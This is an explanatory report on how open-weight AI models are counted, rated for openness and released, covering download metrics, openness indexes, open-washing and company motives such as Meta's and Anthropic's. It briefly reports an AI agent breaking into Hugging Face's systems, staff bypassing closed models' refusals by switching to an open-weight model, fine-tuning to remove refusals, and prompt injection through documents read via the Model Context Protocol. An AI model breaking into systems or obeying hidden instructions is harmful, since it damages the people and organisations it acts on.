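Even Hugging Face's total for Qwen is hard to reconcile with *The ATOM Report*. Lambert and Brand counted 153.6 million Qwen downloads in February 2026, a pace that would give about 1.1 billion in seven months. Downloads may have grown faster after that, and Hugging Face also counts the kinds of model that Lambert and Brand leave out. Their report also gives two totals for the 1,500 models, "over 3 billion" in the methods description and 2.04 billion in the results. They don't explain the difference, but the lower total uses older data from which they had removed suspicious spikes, and the higher total may not use that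 cleaned data.

With gaps this large, a single total means little unless its publisher also says which websites, models and requests it includes. Lambert and Brand argue that the broad trends survive these problems, and Longpre and colleagues recommend their data for trends and relative popularity, not for exact numbers. This seems right, since Qwen's rise shows up under every method, but a company's claimed 20% lead over a rival might not.

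### Correcting for size and age

A small model is cheap to run and appears in more automated tests, so it will nearly always get more downloads than a huge one. An old model has also had longer to collect them. Lambert and Brand's Relative Adoption Metric (RAM) deals with both problems by comparing a model with others of similar size at the same age:

$$\text{RAM}(m,t)=\frac{D(m,t)}{C_{10}(b,t)}$$

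Here *D* is the number of downloads that model *m* has received *t* days after release, and *C*₁₀ is the number that the tenth most downloaded model in the same size class, *b*, had at that age. The score uses seven size classes and seven checkpoints, from 7 to 365 days after release. A score above 1 means that the model had more downloads than the tenth-placed model at the same age. Lambert and Brand chose tenth place over the average because one very popular model can raise a class's average about tenfold.

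Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, had about 2.4 million downloads after 30 days. The tenth-placed model in its class had 500,000 at that age, so Qwen3.5-4B scored 4.8. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 20.3 after 180 days. It has far fewer downloads than the most popular small Qwen models, but it is one of the most successful releases so far for its size. American companies therefore look stronger by this measure than in total downloads.

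RAM gives a good idea of how a new model is doing, and Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index run by Lambert's newsletter, now shows it next to raw downloads. But a low early score can mislead. DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1 at every checkpoint in the report, yet by May 2026 it had 16 million downloads, the fourth-highest total in its class. RAM is also based on the same requests as any other download count, so a model's score rises if automated tests use it more than others of its size. A hosting firm that downloads a model once and serves it to a million users still counts as one download.

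### Counting use at the other end

Records from companies that run models for others can show part of the use that download counts miss. OpenRouter passes customers' requests on to many different models and counts the tokens, or short pieces of text, that the models read and write. If a host downloads a model once and it answers a million people through OpenRouter, the model will still have a large token count.

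OpenRouter's figures, which Lambert and Brand also analyse, show less use of Meta's Llama than its downloads suggest. Llama had the second-highest number of downloads in March 2026, but its share of tokens among open models had fallen from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. OpenRouter supplied data only for each month's ten leading open models, so Llama may still have had some use. Even so, the fall suggests that many of its later downloads came from habit or automatic software. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, by contrast, had few downloads but reached 27.2% of tokens within about a month of its release.

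Chinese models' share of these tokens rose from 2.8% to more than 70% in 14 months, so the token data support the trend in downloads. But Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter's data, because its customers are a small and unusual group and its figures are skewed towards models that no other service offers. If a bank downloads Llama and runs it on its own servers, neither data set records that use.

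### Counting the releases themselves

Some rankings give more weight to what companies publish than to how much people use it. AI World, whose charts Hugging Face reprints in its spring review, compares large technology companies by the number of repositories they create on the Hub, and Nvidia comes first.

Such a count can mislead because repositories are very unequal. A company can upload one model in five file formats and create five repositories, while a model that took a year to train may fill only one. By August 2026, Nvidia and AMD had each published more than 200 new models that year, more than any other company. Both sell chips, and many of their uploads are versions of models adjusted to run well on those chips. According to the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), AMD uploaded many converted versions of very large models but released no original model above 100 billion parameters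 in the first seven months of the year. The conversions are useful to AMD's customers, but they take much less work than training a model, and someone else had already decided to publish the weights.

### Popular models and safe ones

All these measures track reach, and the better ones do it well. Counts of derivatives also show influence. Qwen was the starting point for 69% of the new derivatives that Lambert and Brand counted in February 2026, so a weakness in Qwen's training could carry over to thousands of other models. That is a good reason to find out how carefully Alibaba tests its models, but download data doesn't show this. Longpre and colleagues recorded models' size, languages, training methods and licences, and found that disclosure of training data had declined. The data they list doesn't include tests of dangerous abilities or reports of misuse.

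The counts also don't distinguish good uses from bad ones. If one person fine-tunes a model to summarise patients' notes and another fine-tunes it to stop refusing dangerous requests, both versions add to the developer's count of derivatives. In one case from the August review, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. Staff asked leading closed models to analyse the attack code, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the staff used a compressed copy of Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2. Attackers could download the same model, and their download would count the same as the staff's.

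Download totals can make a cautious company look unsuccessful. Hugging Face's spring review found that interest in a model usually peaks almost immediately after release, and that developers who don't publish frequent updates quickly lose share to those who do. A company that spends two more months testing a model loses two months of downloads, and perhaps its place in the ranking if a rival launches first. RAM is fairer in this respect because it starts counting on the day of release, but the delay still gives competitors time to raise the standard the model must meet.

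## How open are the models that companies call open?

An openness index rates how much of a model or its making the developer has disclosed or licensed for use. Unlike a download count, it can distinguish a model released only as weights from one released with everything needed to rebuild it. Three such indexes differ in what they rate and how. The Model Openness Framework sorts models into classes, depending on which parts the developer published and under what licences. The European Open Source AI Index grades models feature by feature. The Foundation Model Transparency Index grades companies on what they disclose, whether or not they publish any weights.

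The examples here are gpt-oss-120b and OLMo. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, along with a smaller model. OLMo is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that tries to publish everything about how it makes them.

### Parts and licences

White, Haddad and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, divide a release into 17 components of code, data and documentation. They separate two ideas that the word "open" tends to blur. A release is more complete the more components it includes, and a component is open if its licence lets anyone use, study, change and share it. To reach a class, a developer must publish every component that the class requires, with an acceptable licence on each:

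- *Class III, Open Model*: the architecture (the design of the neural network), the final weights, a technical report, test results, a model card and a data card, which describes the training data.
- *Class II, Open Tooling*: everything in Class III, plus the code for training, testing and running the model, and the data used to test it.
- *Class I, Open Science*: everything in Class II, plus the training data, the code that prepared it, a research paper and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training.

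According to *MOT* (Le Hors, 2026), Class III is enough for people to build a product or fine-tune the model. With Class II they can also check the developer's test scores, and with Class I they can audit the whole process and train a similar model themselves.

The Model Openness Framework's licence rules are strict for everything except training data. LF AI & Data's *MOF Specification* (2025), the official version of the framework, requires developers to publish a model's architecture as code under a licence that the Open Source Initiative has approved. White and colleagues accept training data under any licence or none, as long as the developer provides the data.

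A single restrictive licence can disqualify a whole release. White and colleagues' framework doesn't class BLOOM, a large multilingual model from the research collaboration BigScience, as open, because its OpenRAIL licence (RAIL stands for "responsible AI licence") restricts how people may use it. A developer who forbids harmful uses can therefore get a worse result than one who allows everything, even though such a ban is an attempt at caution, which may not stop many people.

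The table compares the two example models, using the European Open Source AI Index's *GPT OSS* and *OLMo* pages. The OLMo version is Olmo 3.1 32B, from December 2025.

| Component | gpt-oss-120b | Olmo 3.1 32B | Lowest class that requires it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Published, Apache 2.0 | Published, Apache 2.0 | III |
| Model card | Published | Published | III |
| Description of the training data | None listed | Published | III |
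| Training code | None listed | Published | II |
| Training data | None listed | Published, for both pre-training and fine-tuning | I |
| Research paper | Model card only, no peer-reviewed paper | Detailed preprint and a conference paper | I |

By these rules, gpt-oss-120b seems to miss even Class III. It has no data card, and its Apache licence covers only the weights, while the framework also requires open licences on the documents. OpenAI also attaches a usage policy, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and White and colleagues exclude releases that limit acceptable uses. But OpenAI could fix all of this by adding a data card and changing its terms, without publishing any training data or code.

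OLMo probably belongs in Class I. The one important requirement that the European index doesn't check is the intermediate checkpoints.

Nobody verifies these classes centrally. Developers fill in a web form, which tells them their class and gives them a badge to display, and other people can dispute claims they think are false. A badge is therefore only as reliable as the developer's answers, unless someone checks them. Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University report, recommend the framework as the reference standard for judging whether an AI system is open enough to certify as a digital public good. No AI system had yet received that certification.

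### Grading feature by feature

The European Open Source AI Index is a nonprofit project at Radboud University in the Netherlands. It grew out of a table of chatbots that its founders and their colleagues launched in July 2023. Its two founders, Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025), compare openness to press freedom, which also has several elements and comes in degrees, so they avoid dividing models into open and closed.

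The method has 14 dimensions, and reviewers grade a model as open, partial or closed on each one, with links to their evidence:

- *Availability*: the data for the base model (the model after pre-training) and for the finished model, the weights of both, and the training code.
- *Documentation*: explanations of the code and the hardware or architecture, a preprint, a peer-reviewed paper, a model card and a datasheet describing the data.
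- *Access*: a packaged version that is easy to install, an API and the licence.

By August 2026 the website showed only 12 of these, without the package and the API.

For gpt-oss, the index has evidence of published weights, a detailed model card and a description of the architecture. The entries for both kinds of data, the training code, its documentation and the datasheet are blank. For OLMo, the index has evidence of all of these. The reviewers say its preprint goes into "impressive detail" about the data, training and testing.

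The European Open Source AI Index listed 123 entries on 27 August 2026, apparently from most to least open, though many adjacent entries are probably tied. OLMo was 4th, gpt-oss was 61st and Meta's Llama 4 was 86th. Alibaba's Qwen, the most downloaded family of open-weight models, was 118th, so a model's popularity is a poor guide to how much its developer has published.

A company's models can also rank far apart, so a claim that the company is open should specify the model. Meta's speech transcription model, Omnilingual ASR, ranked 16th, 70 places above Llama 4. OpenAI's older speech model, Whisper, ranked 20th. Both companies have been more open with these specialised models than with their better-known language models.

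BLOOMZ, a chat model built on BLOOM, ranked third, although White and colleagues would not call BLOOM open at all. On a graded index, a model can lose points for its restrictive licence and still get credit for published data and code. But someone has to decide how much a good paper should make up for a missing dataset, and reasonable people will disagree. The class system requires everything, so no one has to make that decision.

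The openness index from the research firm Artificial Analysis shows the same contrast between the example models. The firm gave OLMo 89 points, the highest score when the index launched (Artificial Analysis, 2025). *Openness Index V1.0*, a draft of the scoring rules, uses gpt-oss-120b as an example of both the best score for a licence and the worst for disclosing pre-training data.

### A hundred questions for companies

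The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a broader measure, for which researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other universities ask 100 yes-or-no questions about what each company tells the public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) has 34 questions about the data, computing power and labour that went into the model ("upstream"), 30 about the model itself, and 36 about how people use it and how the company supervises that use ("downstream"). Only one question is about whether the company has released the weights, so a company with a closed model could in principle score 99.

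The index grades each company on its flagship model. OpenAI therefore counts as a closed developer, and gpt-oss has no score. OLMo has none either, because Ai2 was not among the 13 companies graded.

Some of the questions are still easy to apply to these models. Both would get the point for open weights. OLMo would also do well on the questions about access to training data and code, where gpt-oss would fail. On computing power, OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. Other questions suit neither model, such as those about where users live and which large businesses use the model. Ai2 and OpenAI have little to report there, because people can run these models on their own machines without telling the developer.

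The mean score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40.69 in December 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14.

On average, the five companies with open-weight flagships (IBM, AI21 Labs, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba) did better than the eight with closed ones. This sounds like evidence that companies that publish weights are more forthcoming in general. But the groups are small, and the gap depends heavily on which companies are in them. These averages can be worked out from the published scores and group means:

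| Companies included | Open-weight average | Closed average |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 50 | 35 |
| All except IBM | 39 | 35 |
| All except the top scorer in each group (IBM and Writer) | 39 | 29 |
| All except IBM and AI21 Labs | 30 | 35 |

Leaving out IBM shrinks the gap from 15 points to 4. This is a little unfair to the open-weight group, because the closed group also has an unusually high scorer in Writer, which makes AI tools for businesses. Without IBM and Writer, the gap is 10 points. But the gap reverses if both IBM and AI21 Labs are left out. The remaining open-weight companies, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, are the ones whose open-weight models are most popular, and they average 30, compared with about 41 for Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

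A company's customers may affect its score more than its policy on weights does. The three highest scorers, IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer, all sell mainly to other businesses. According to Stanford CRFM, such companies got about five times as many upstream points as the rest. A bank buying an AI system is probably more likely than a user of a free app to insist on knowing where the training data came from.

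IBM's standing also depends heavily on which index is used. Its Granite model ranked only 71st on the European list, although the company had a record score on the transparency index. This is probably because the transparency index mostly gives credit for describing the work, while the European index also gives credit for publishing the materials. A company can explain where its data came from and how it was filtered without letting anyone download it.

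### Why the fall from 58 to 40 is hard to interpret

The means for the two years are not directly comparable, so the drop does not by itself show a collapse in transparency. The 2025 edition was the first to change the questions. It added topics such as the cost of the model and whether test questions had also appeared in the training data, and it raised the standard for several old questions so that vague answers no longer earned a point.

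The set of companies also changed. DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney were added in 2025 and scored 21.5 on average. Without them, the 2025 mean would have been about 49.

Companies also cooperated less. In 2024, 74% of those contacted agreed to report on their own practices, but only 30% did in 2025. The researchers had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher. Part of the fall in scores may therefore reflect less effort spent on the index, though the public gets less information either way.

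Some of the decline is real. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used to train its model, and how much carbon this had emitted. In 2025 it disclosed none of these. Changing standards also don't affect rankings within a year, since every company faces the same questions. Among the six companies graded in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023, but last and second to last in 2025.

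### Open-washing

Critics accuse a company of open-washing when it calls a product open to get the credit but withholds most of what openness requires. The term predates *Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024), which made the most detailed case that AI companies were doing this. The paper surveyed 40 text generators and 6 image generators and found that many of the models described as open source were "'open weight' at best".

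"Rethinking Open Source Generative AI" describes a common pattern it calls "release by blogpost". A company announces a model in a post that calls it open source and includes a table of impressive test scores. The post looks scientific, but there is no peer-reviewed paper and little information about how the company trained the model. News outlets then repeat the open-source label. The paper's main example is Meta, which introduced Llama 2 and Llama 3 as open source although it published little besides the weights.

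Liesenfeld and Dingemanse think this does lasting damage, because projects that publish everything find it harder to attract funding when a company gets the benefits of the label without doing the work. They compare this to fair-trade coffee, which began as a way to help farmers but later became a marketing tool for multinationals, weakening the standards.

The European Union's AI Act gave companies another reason to call their models open. A February 2024 draft exempted providers of models under a "free and open" licence from keeping detailed technical documentation on training and testing, and required them only to publish a summary of the training content. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse warned that a company could put an open licence on its weights, the hardest part of a model to interpret, and escape scrutiny of everything else. The final Act, which the EU adopted later that year, kept a similar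 exemption but denied it to models that it classes as posing a systemic risk. This limits the danger because the most capable models are the most likely to be in that class, but providers of smaller models can still use the exemption.

Not every incomplete release is open-washing. OpenAI's model card accurately calls the gpt-oss models "open-weight", though Fortune (2025) reported that experts considered them "hardly 'open'" because OpenAI kept its training data and methods secret. The charge is fairer against companies that call open-weight models "open source". Liesenfeld (2025) accused Mistral of this when it published its Mistral 3 models without their training data.

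People can also disagree about what the label applies to, as they did over Lumo, a chatbot from the privacy company Proton. The European Open Source AI Index called Lumo the least open "open" assistant because Proton had not said which models it was built on. Proton replied that Lumo isn't a model, that it uses open models named in its privacy policy, and that Lumo's own code is open source. An app's code and the model behind it can have different licences, so a user who reads "open source" in an advertisement can't tell which one the company means.

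The best defence of open-weight releases is that weights are what most users need. White and colleagues partly support this, saying that Class III, which includes no training data or training code, is enough to modify a model and build on it. Interconnects' *gpt-oss* points out that people can put OpenAI's models into commercial products or use them to train other models. Few users could use the full training data anyway, because almost no one can afford to train a large model.

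This is a good argument for publishing weights even when a company can't or won't publish the rest. A hospital that wants to summarise notes without sending them to an outside company will get more from a strong open-weight model than from a weaker one with perfect documentation. But the argument is much weaker for researchers, who may need the training data to find out whether a model did well on a test because the answers were in that data. It also doesn't justify the term "open source", since a company that believes weights are enough can say that it publishes weights.

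### Which disclosures bear on safety

About 30 of the transparency index's 100 questions concern the prevention of serious harm. They cover, for example, whether the company tested the model for risks before release, whether outsiders also tested it, what level of risk would make the company act, how it protects the weights from theft, whether it reports misuse, and whether it protects whistleblowers. Most of the other questions cover matters such as how much water the company used in training, what it paid for licensed data and how it organises its staff. People may have good reasons to ask about these, but the answers won't show whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

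A company with a score of 40 might therefore have answered all of the safety questions or none. Anyone using the index to judge safety should look at the individual answers instead of the total.

Information about training data is harder to classify. Readers learn little about how dangerous a model is from the languages in its training data, but a description of how the developer filtered the data could show whether it removed instructions for making weapons. Overlap between training data and test questions also matters, because a model's score may be misleading if it has memorised the answers. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed this overlap.

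The other two ratings cover safety much less. White and colleagues explicitly exclude safety from their framework, along with red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They require developers to publish test results but let them choose what to test, and they only recommend that a model card discuss risks. A developer could reach Class I without checking whether its model can help with a cyberattack. None of the European index's 14 dimensions covers such checks either.

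OLMo's high marks mean that outsiders have the materials to investigate it thoroughly. Researchers can search its training data for dangerous material or trace an unwanted behavior to the stage of training where it began. This benefits safety research only if someone does the work, and Ai2 would have the same marks if nobody did. Similarly, OpenAI's low marks for data and code don't show that it tested gpt-oss carelessly.

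Even a relevant disclosure can have too little detail to rely on. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually publish some results from risk tests, but often without the code and prompts that others would need to repeat the tests. If a company reports that its model refused 98% of dangerous requests but doesn't publish the requests, readers can't tell whether they were hard to refuse. Only some companies let outside evaluators test a model before release.

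## What can a release reveal about a company's motives?

Companies usually present a free release as a benefit to the public, and it often is one. But they also have business reasons to publish code and models, and those reasons would apply even to a company that didn't care about safety. A release is therefore evidence of good intentions only to the extent that business reasons don't explain it.

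### Business reasons to publish

A company can hurt a competitor by giving away something similar to what the competitor sells. In *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, Stratechery business analyst Ben Thompson writes that OpenAI and Anthropic have together lost tens of billions of dollars building leading models, which open models, mostly from China, then imitate, making their abilities cheap. Giving models away suits a company that earns its money elsewhere, as Meta does from advertising.

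Free software can also become a standard. Once most researchers use a company's tools, their inventions tend to work with those tools, so the company can easily adopt the inventions. *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (Osborne, 2024) quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, telling shareholders that the wide use of PyTorch had "been very valuable for us" for this reason. It also cites a leaked 2023 Google memo whose author wanted Google to control the ecosystem around open-source AI and benefit from other people's work on it.

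Publishing code lets a company share the cost of upkeep, because outsiders find bugs and add features, work the company would otherwise have to pay for. Even direct competitors sometimes maintain a program together if none of them makes money by selling it. Popular projects also help with hiring, since they attract applicants who already know the company's software.

A company whose model is well behind the best ones couldn't charge much for access anyway, so it loses little by publishing the weights and may win users by doing so. Meta, for example, has long favoured open releases but struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026).

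Other companies sell what people need to run a free model. Nvidia published instructions for running Muse Glimmer, a small open-weight model from Meta, on Nvidia chips. Meta published a much larger model in October 2026, and *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) listed services run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the places to get the weights. Google can therefore charge customers for running Meta's model while keeping its own Gemini models closed.

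Openness can also help a company in its dealings with governments. The EU AI Act has an exemption for openly licensed models, although it doesn't cover frontier models (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). In the United States, the Trump administration told developers in August 2026 that it wouldn't put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, according to two anonymous sources in a Reuters story carried by Geo News (*Meta launches new AI model Muse Glimmer as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*, 2026). Zuckerberg asked the government to ease restrictions on training data on the day Meta released Muse Glimmer, and a company can make such a request more comfortably when it has just given something away. He said that foreign developers of open models had an advantage.

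### Why companies donate software

Osborne, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, studied 43 AI software projects that their owners had donated to the Linux Foundation between May 2018 and October 2022. He went beyond the companies' public statements and questioned the people involved. The code is usually public before a donation, but the company gives up control of the project. The foundation takes over jobs such as funding and marketing, and it requires open governance, so the original owner can no longer make all the decisions.

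Of the 43 projects, all except PyTorch went to the LF AI & Data Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. For these 42, Osborne collected 40 of the presentations that companies gave before donating and 37 of the blog posts that followed. He also interviewed ten maintainers and two foundation employees, and sent maintainers a questionnaire. He got replies from 16 projects, but none from PyTorch. The table gives his percentages as numbers of respondents.

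| Reason for donating | Respondents who called it important |
|---|---|
| Attracting outside contributors | 16 of 16 |
| Getting more people to use the software | 14 |
| Using the foundation's services, such as marketing | 14 |
| Moving to open governance | 13 |
| Improving the company's reputation | 12 |
| Speeding up development | 11 |
| Influencing industry standards | 10 |

In interviews, maintainers explained how the top reason works. The maintainer of Ludwig, a machine-learning tool, said that companies don't like contributing to a project that a potential competitor owns, so they are more willing to help once a neutral foundation takes it over. A maintainer of another project, ONNX-MLIR, said his company kept doing the same work as before but expected "a community helping us achieve our own goals". Companies don't always get that help. A maintainer of Kedro, a data-science tool from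 a management consultancy, had rejected outside contributions because they weren't good enough, and the company has to pay for the time spent training newcomers.

Some motives were more generous or more personal. Several maintainers wanted to give something back to the open-source community because their own products depended on its work. Ludwig's maintainer called the project his "baby" and donated it so that it would survive after he left the company. Kedro's clients had worried about what would happen if the team disappeared, and its developers also wanted to use chat programs that were hard to get approved at their company. Six of the 16 respondents said that developers had pushed for the donation, while seven said that managers had decided on it. Describing a donation in terms of "a company's motive" can therefore obscure whether developers and managers wanted it for the same reasons.

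None of the reasons in Osborne's final list is about preventing serious harm. The closest is improving the software's quality. Most of the projects were everyday tools for building models or handling data, so this isn't a criticism of the donors. But it means that companies commonly donate software without any thought of safety.

Sixteen replies is a small sample, and people who agree to discuss a donation may be prouder of it than those who don't. Osborne also worked for the Linux Foundation as a research contractor, which he discloses. The self-selection and his tie to the foundation would probably make the answers more flattering, yet the reasons people gave were still quite commercial. A bigger limitation is that he studied software rather than models. He thinks some of the same motives, such as reputation and wider use, probably apply to model releases, but he didn't test this.

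PyTorch is the best-known donation in the sample, and the one with the least direct evidence about motives. Maintainers of other projects, who had no inside knowledge of Meta's decision, guessed that Meta wanted to finish off TensorFlow, Google's competing library, and one called the donation "a death knell". The evidence about what followed is firmer. In a 2024 study cited by Osborne, Yue and Nagle found that Meta's contributions fell significantly after the donation, chipmakers' contributions rose, and the total did not increase.

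### The Model Context Protocol

Anthropic's donation of the Model Context Protocol came after Osborne's study and is a useful test of it. The protocol is a set of rules for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, such as a calendar or a company's files. Anthropic published it in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year. In December 2025 Anthropic donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body that Anthropic set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block within the Linux Foundation.

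Osborne's findings fit this case well. A protocol is useful only if many companies follow it, and they are more likely to rely on one that no competitor controls. Anthropic also benefits each time someone builds a tool that uses the protocol, because Claude can then use that tool. Recruiting contributors was probably less important, as the project was already popular. Osborne similarly suggests that setting a standard with PyTorch may have mattered more to Meta than finding contributors.

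This test is easy to pass, though, because the list of business reasons is so long that almost any donation would match a few of them. What Anthropic gave up is more informative. It lost the ability to change the protocol in its own favour, but it kept Claude, the product it sells. A company with no interest in safety would have had the same reasons to donate the protocol.

The protocol itself is also not a safety measure. It lets models do more, which gives attackers new opportunities, such as hiding instructions in a document that a connected model will read. The donation doesn't show whether Anthropic is handling that problem well.

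### Meta and Alibaba change course

Meta has been more open than most companies about why it publishes its models. When it released Llama 2 in 2023, Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, wrote that "Openness isn't altruism" and that Meta believed openness was in its own interest. He expected outside researchers to find problems faster than Meta's own teams could, which would make the model better and safer.

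Zuckerberg argued for releasing Llama openly in a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He compared Llama to Linux, the free operating system that had overtaken its closed competitors. He wanted Meta to avoid depending on another company's AI, having seen how much control Apple had over Meta's phone apps. He also thought open models would be safer because more people could examine them. Finally, he wrote that giving Llama away didn't cut into Meta's revenue because Meta didn't make its money by selling access to models.

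Less than two years later, that last reason had weakened. Griffin and Wagner (2026) write in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* that Llama "ultimately underwhelmed Silicon Valley". Meta hired a new team of researchers, and in April 2026 it launched Muse Spark without publishing the weights. Meta planned to sell access to the model and hoped to open later versions, according to Claw Times, which cited CNBC.

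In August Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). Meta made it by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. On the day of the release, Zuckerberg, in *The Future is for Everyone*, called a balance of power "the foundation of safety" and warned against leaving superintelligence to a few institutions.

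Meta was less definite about its stronger models. When it released Muse Spark 1.3 in early September, it wouldn't say whether it would publish the weights, Constantin reported. In mid-October it published Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as the previous version, 1.2. By then Meta had a better model to sell, Muse Wonder, which is closed. Three days earlier, Cheeky Pint's *Muse Wonder* (2026) had carried an interview with Zuckerberg and his chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, about that model's launch.

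Meta gave away a small model with few conditions and an older large one with more conditions, and kept its best model to itself. A company that publishes only what it can't sell for much would do this, but so would a cautious company that wanted to understand its newest models before letting anyone copy them.

The licence of Muse Spark Open helps a little to separate these explanations. Meta describes it as having "limited commercial terms", which let many developers use the model for free. Limits on commercial use don't stop criminals, so they are probably there to protect Meta's income. Meta also gave the model extra safety training, which suggests caution, so both motives probably played a part.

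Alibaba has moved in the opposite direction with its largest models. It kept earlier Max models closed, including Qwen3-Max in 2025, but by August 2026 Geo News had listed Qwen3.8-Max among the leading open-weight models. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it can make money from either policy. Customers may pay for access to a closed model or rent Alibaba's computers to run an open one.

These reversals show that a company's publishing record is a poor basis for predicting what it will do once its business changes. Muse Spark would have surprised anyone who concluded in 2024 that Meta was committed to openness on principle, but it would have been less surprising to someone who had paid attention to Zuckerberg's remark about revenue.

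But a company committed to safety might also reverse course, since it should stop publishing weights if its models become too dangerous. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta would need to be careful about what it open-sourced. If danger had been the main reason for closing Muse Spark, Meta would probably have described the danger and explained what changed before it published version 1.2. The plan to sell access is a simpler explanation, although Meta may have had both reasons.

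### Costly signals

Any company can say that it takes safety seriously. The claim is more convincing if the company also does something that an insincere company would lose too much by doing. Economists and political scientists call such an act a costly signal.

The economist Michael Spence made the idea famous in 1973 with the example of education. Suppose a difficult degree teaches nothing useful, but talented people can finish it with much less effort than others. Employers can then infer that a graduate is probably talented, because few untalented people will think the degree is worth the effort. If the degree were equally hard for everyone, employers would learn nothing about talent from it, however hard it was.

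New technology can make a signal uninformative by making it easy for everyone to send. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a study of hiring and entrepreneurship, applies Spence's idea to generative AI, which has made polished applications much easier to write. AI has presumably made safety documents easier to write too, so two hundred pages about a model's risks are weaker evidence of effort than when people had to write them all.

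Political scientists use the idea of costly signals to study how governments convince each other that a promise or threat is serious. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied it to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They define costly signals as statements or actions that will leave the sender worse off if it backs down or breaks its word, and they describe four types.

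| Type | When the sender pays | An example from CSET |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Only if it breaks a public commitment | A public promise to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens later | Large investments in facilities for testing |
| Instalment costs | Bit by bit in the future | Continuing checks on AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can earn some of the money back | Investment in models that are easier to interpret |

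*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) introduced the last two types and tested all four in experiments. Each type made the sender more believable when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when the cost was low. The experiments measured what observers believed, and observers may believe a sender who is bluffing.

Meta tried to constrain itself in August 2026, when Zuckerberg said that the company would give its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models. If Meta later ignored those criteria, the directors could object or resign in public, which would embarrass the company. The constraint is fairly weak, because Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes that elect the directors.

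A company can also loosen a commitment by rewriting it. Anthropic had promised to delay potentially catastrophic systems under certain conditions. FoxxeLabs' *Anthropic Weakens Safety Commitments as Competitive Pressures Mount, While Cross-Industry Collaboration Advances* reports that the company has since narrowed these conditions and would delay only while it believed it had a significant lead. A public promise can still have value after such a change, because outsiders can see what the company changed and criticise it, but how much value depends on how much that criticism hurts the company.

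A company that trained a model for its own products would have spent the training money, perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars, even if it had never published the model. So that money shouldn't count as a cost of the release when judging what the release signals. The release costs only what the company loses by publishing, such as customers who would have paid for access. By Zuckerberg's own account, Meta lost very little by releasing Llama.

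Instalment and reducible costs can also be evidence of a company's motives. Paying a team to handle reports of misuse for years after a release is an instalment cost, because the company keeps paying after people have stopped writing about the model. Research into how models work internally is a reducible cost, because it is expensive at first but may later help the company build better products. Such research is still some evidence of commitment to safety if a company that cared only about profit would have chosen a less risky investment.

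### Anthropic's delay, and who gains from waiting

The best-known example in *Decoding Intentions* is the first version of Claude. Anthropic had a working chatbot in 2022 but didn't release it until March 2023, months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. CSET's researchers treat this as an instalment cost, since Anthropic gave up possible revenue for as long as it waited. In their view, the delay showed that the company was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off elsewhere. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, was on OpenAI's board at the time, so she had no obvious reason to flatter a competitor.

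The sacrifice may look bigger now than it did then. Almost nobody in 2022 expected a chatbot to gain a hundred million users within months, so Anthropic could hardly have known how much it was giving up. As evidence of its intent, the delay should be judged by what Anthropic expected to lose. Critics have also suggested that OpenAI's staff already knew how good Claude was. If so, the delay might not have slowed the race between the companies, but that doesn't change what Anthropic was prepared to risk.

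A more serious objection is that Anthropic gained from waiting. A reputation for caution helps it hire researchers who worry about AI and sell to businesses that want a dependable supplier. If the expected gains were larger than the expected losses, a company that cared only about money would have waited too.

People raised this objection again in April 2026. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how Anthropic published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview but kept the model from the public because it was too good at hacking. Anthropic gave selected partners access so they could repair their defences first. About two months later, it released Fable, a version with extra safeguards. Cynics suspected that the original warning about the model's hacking ability had been an advertisement.

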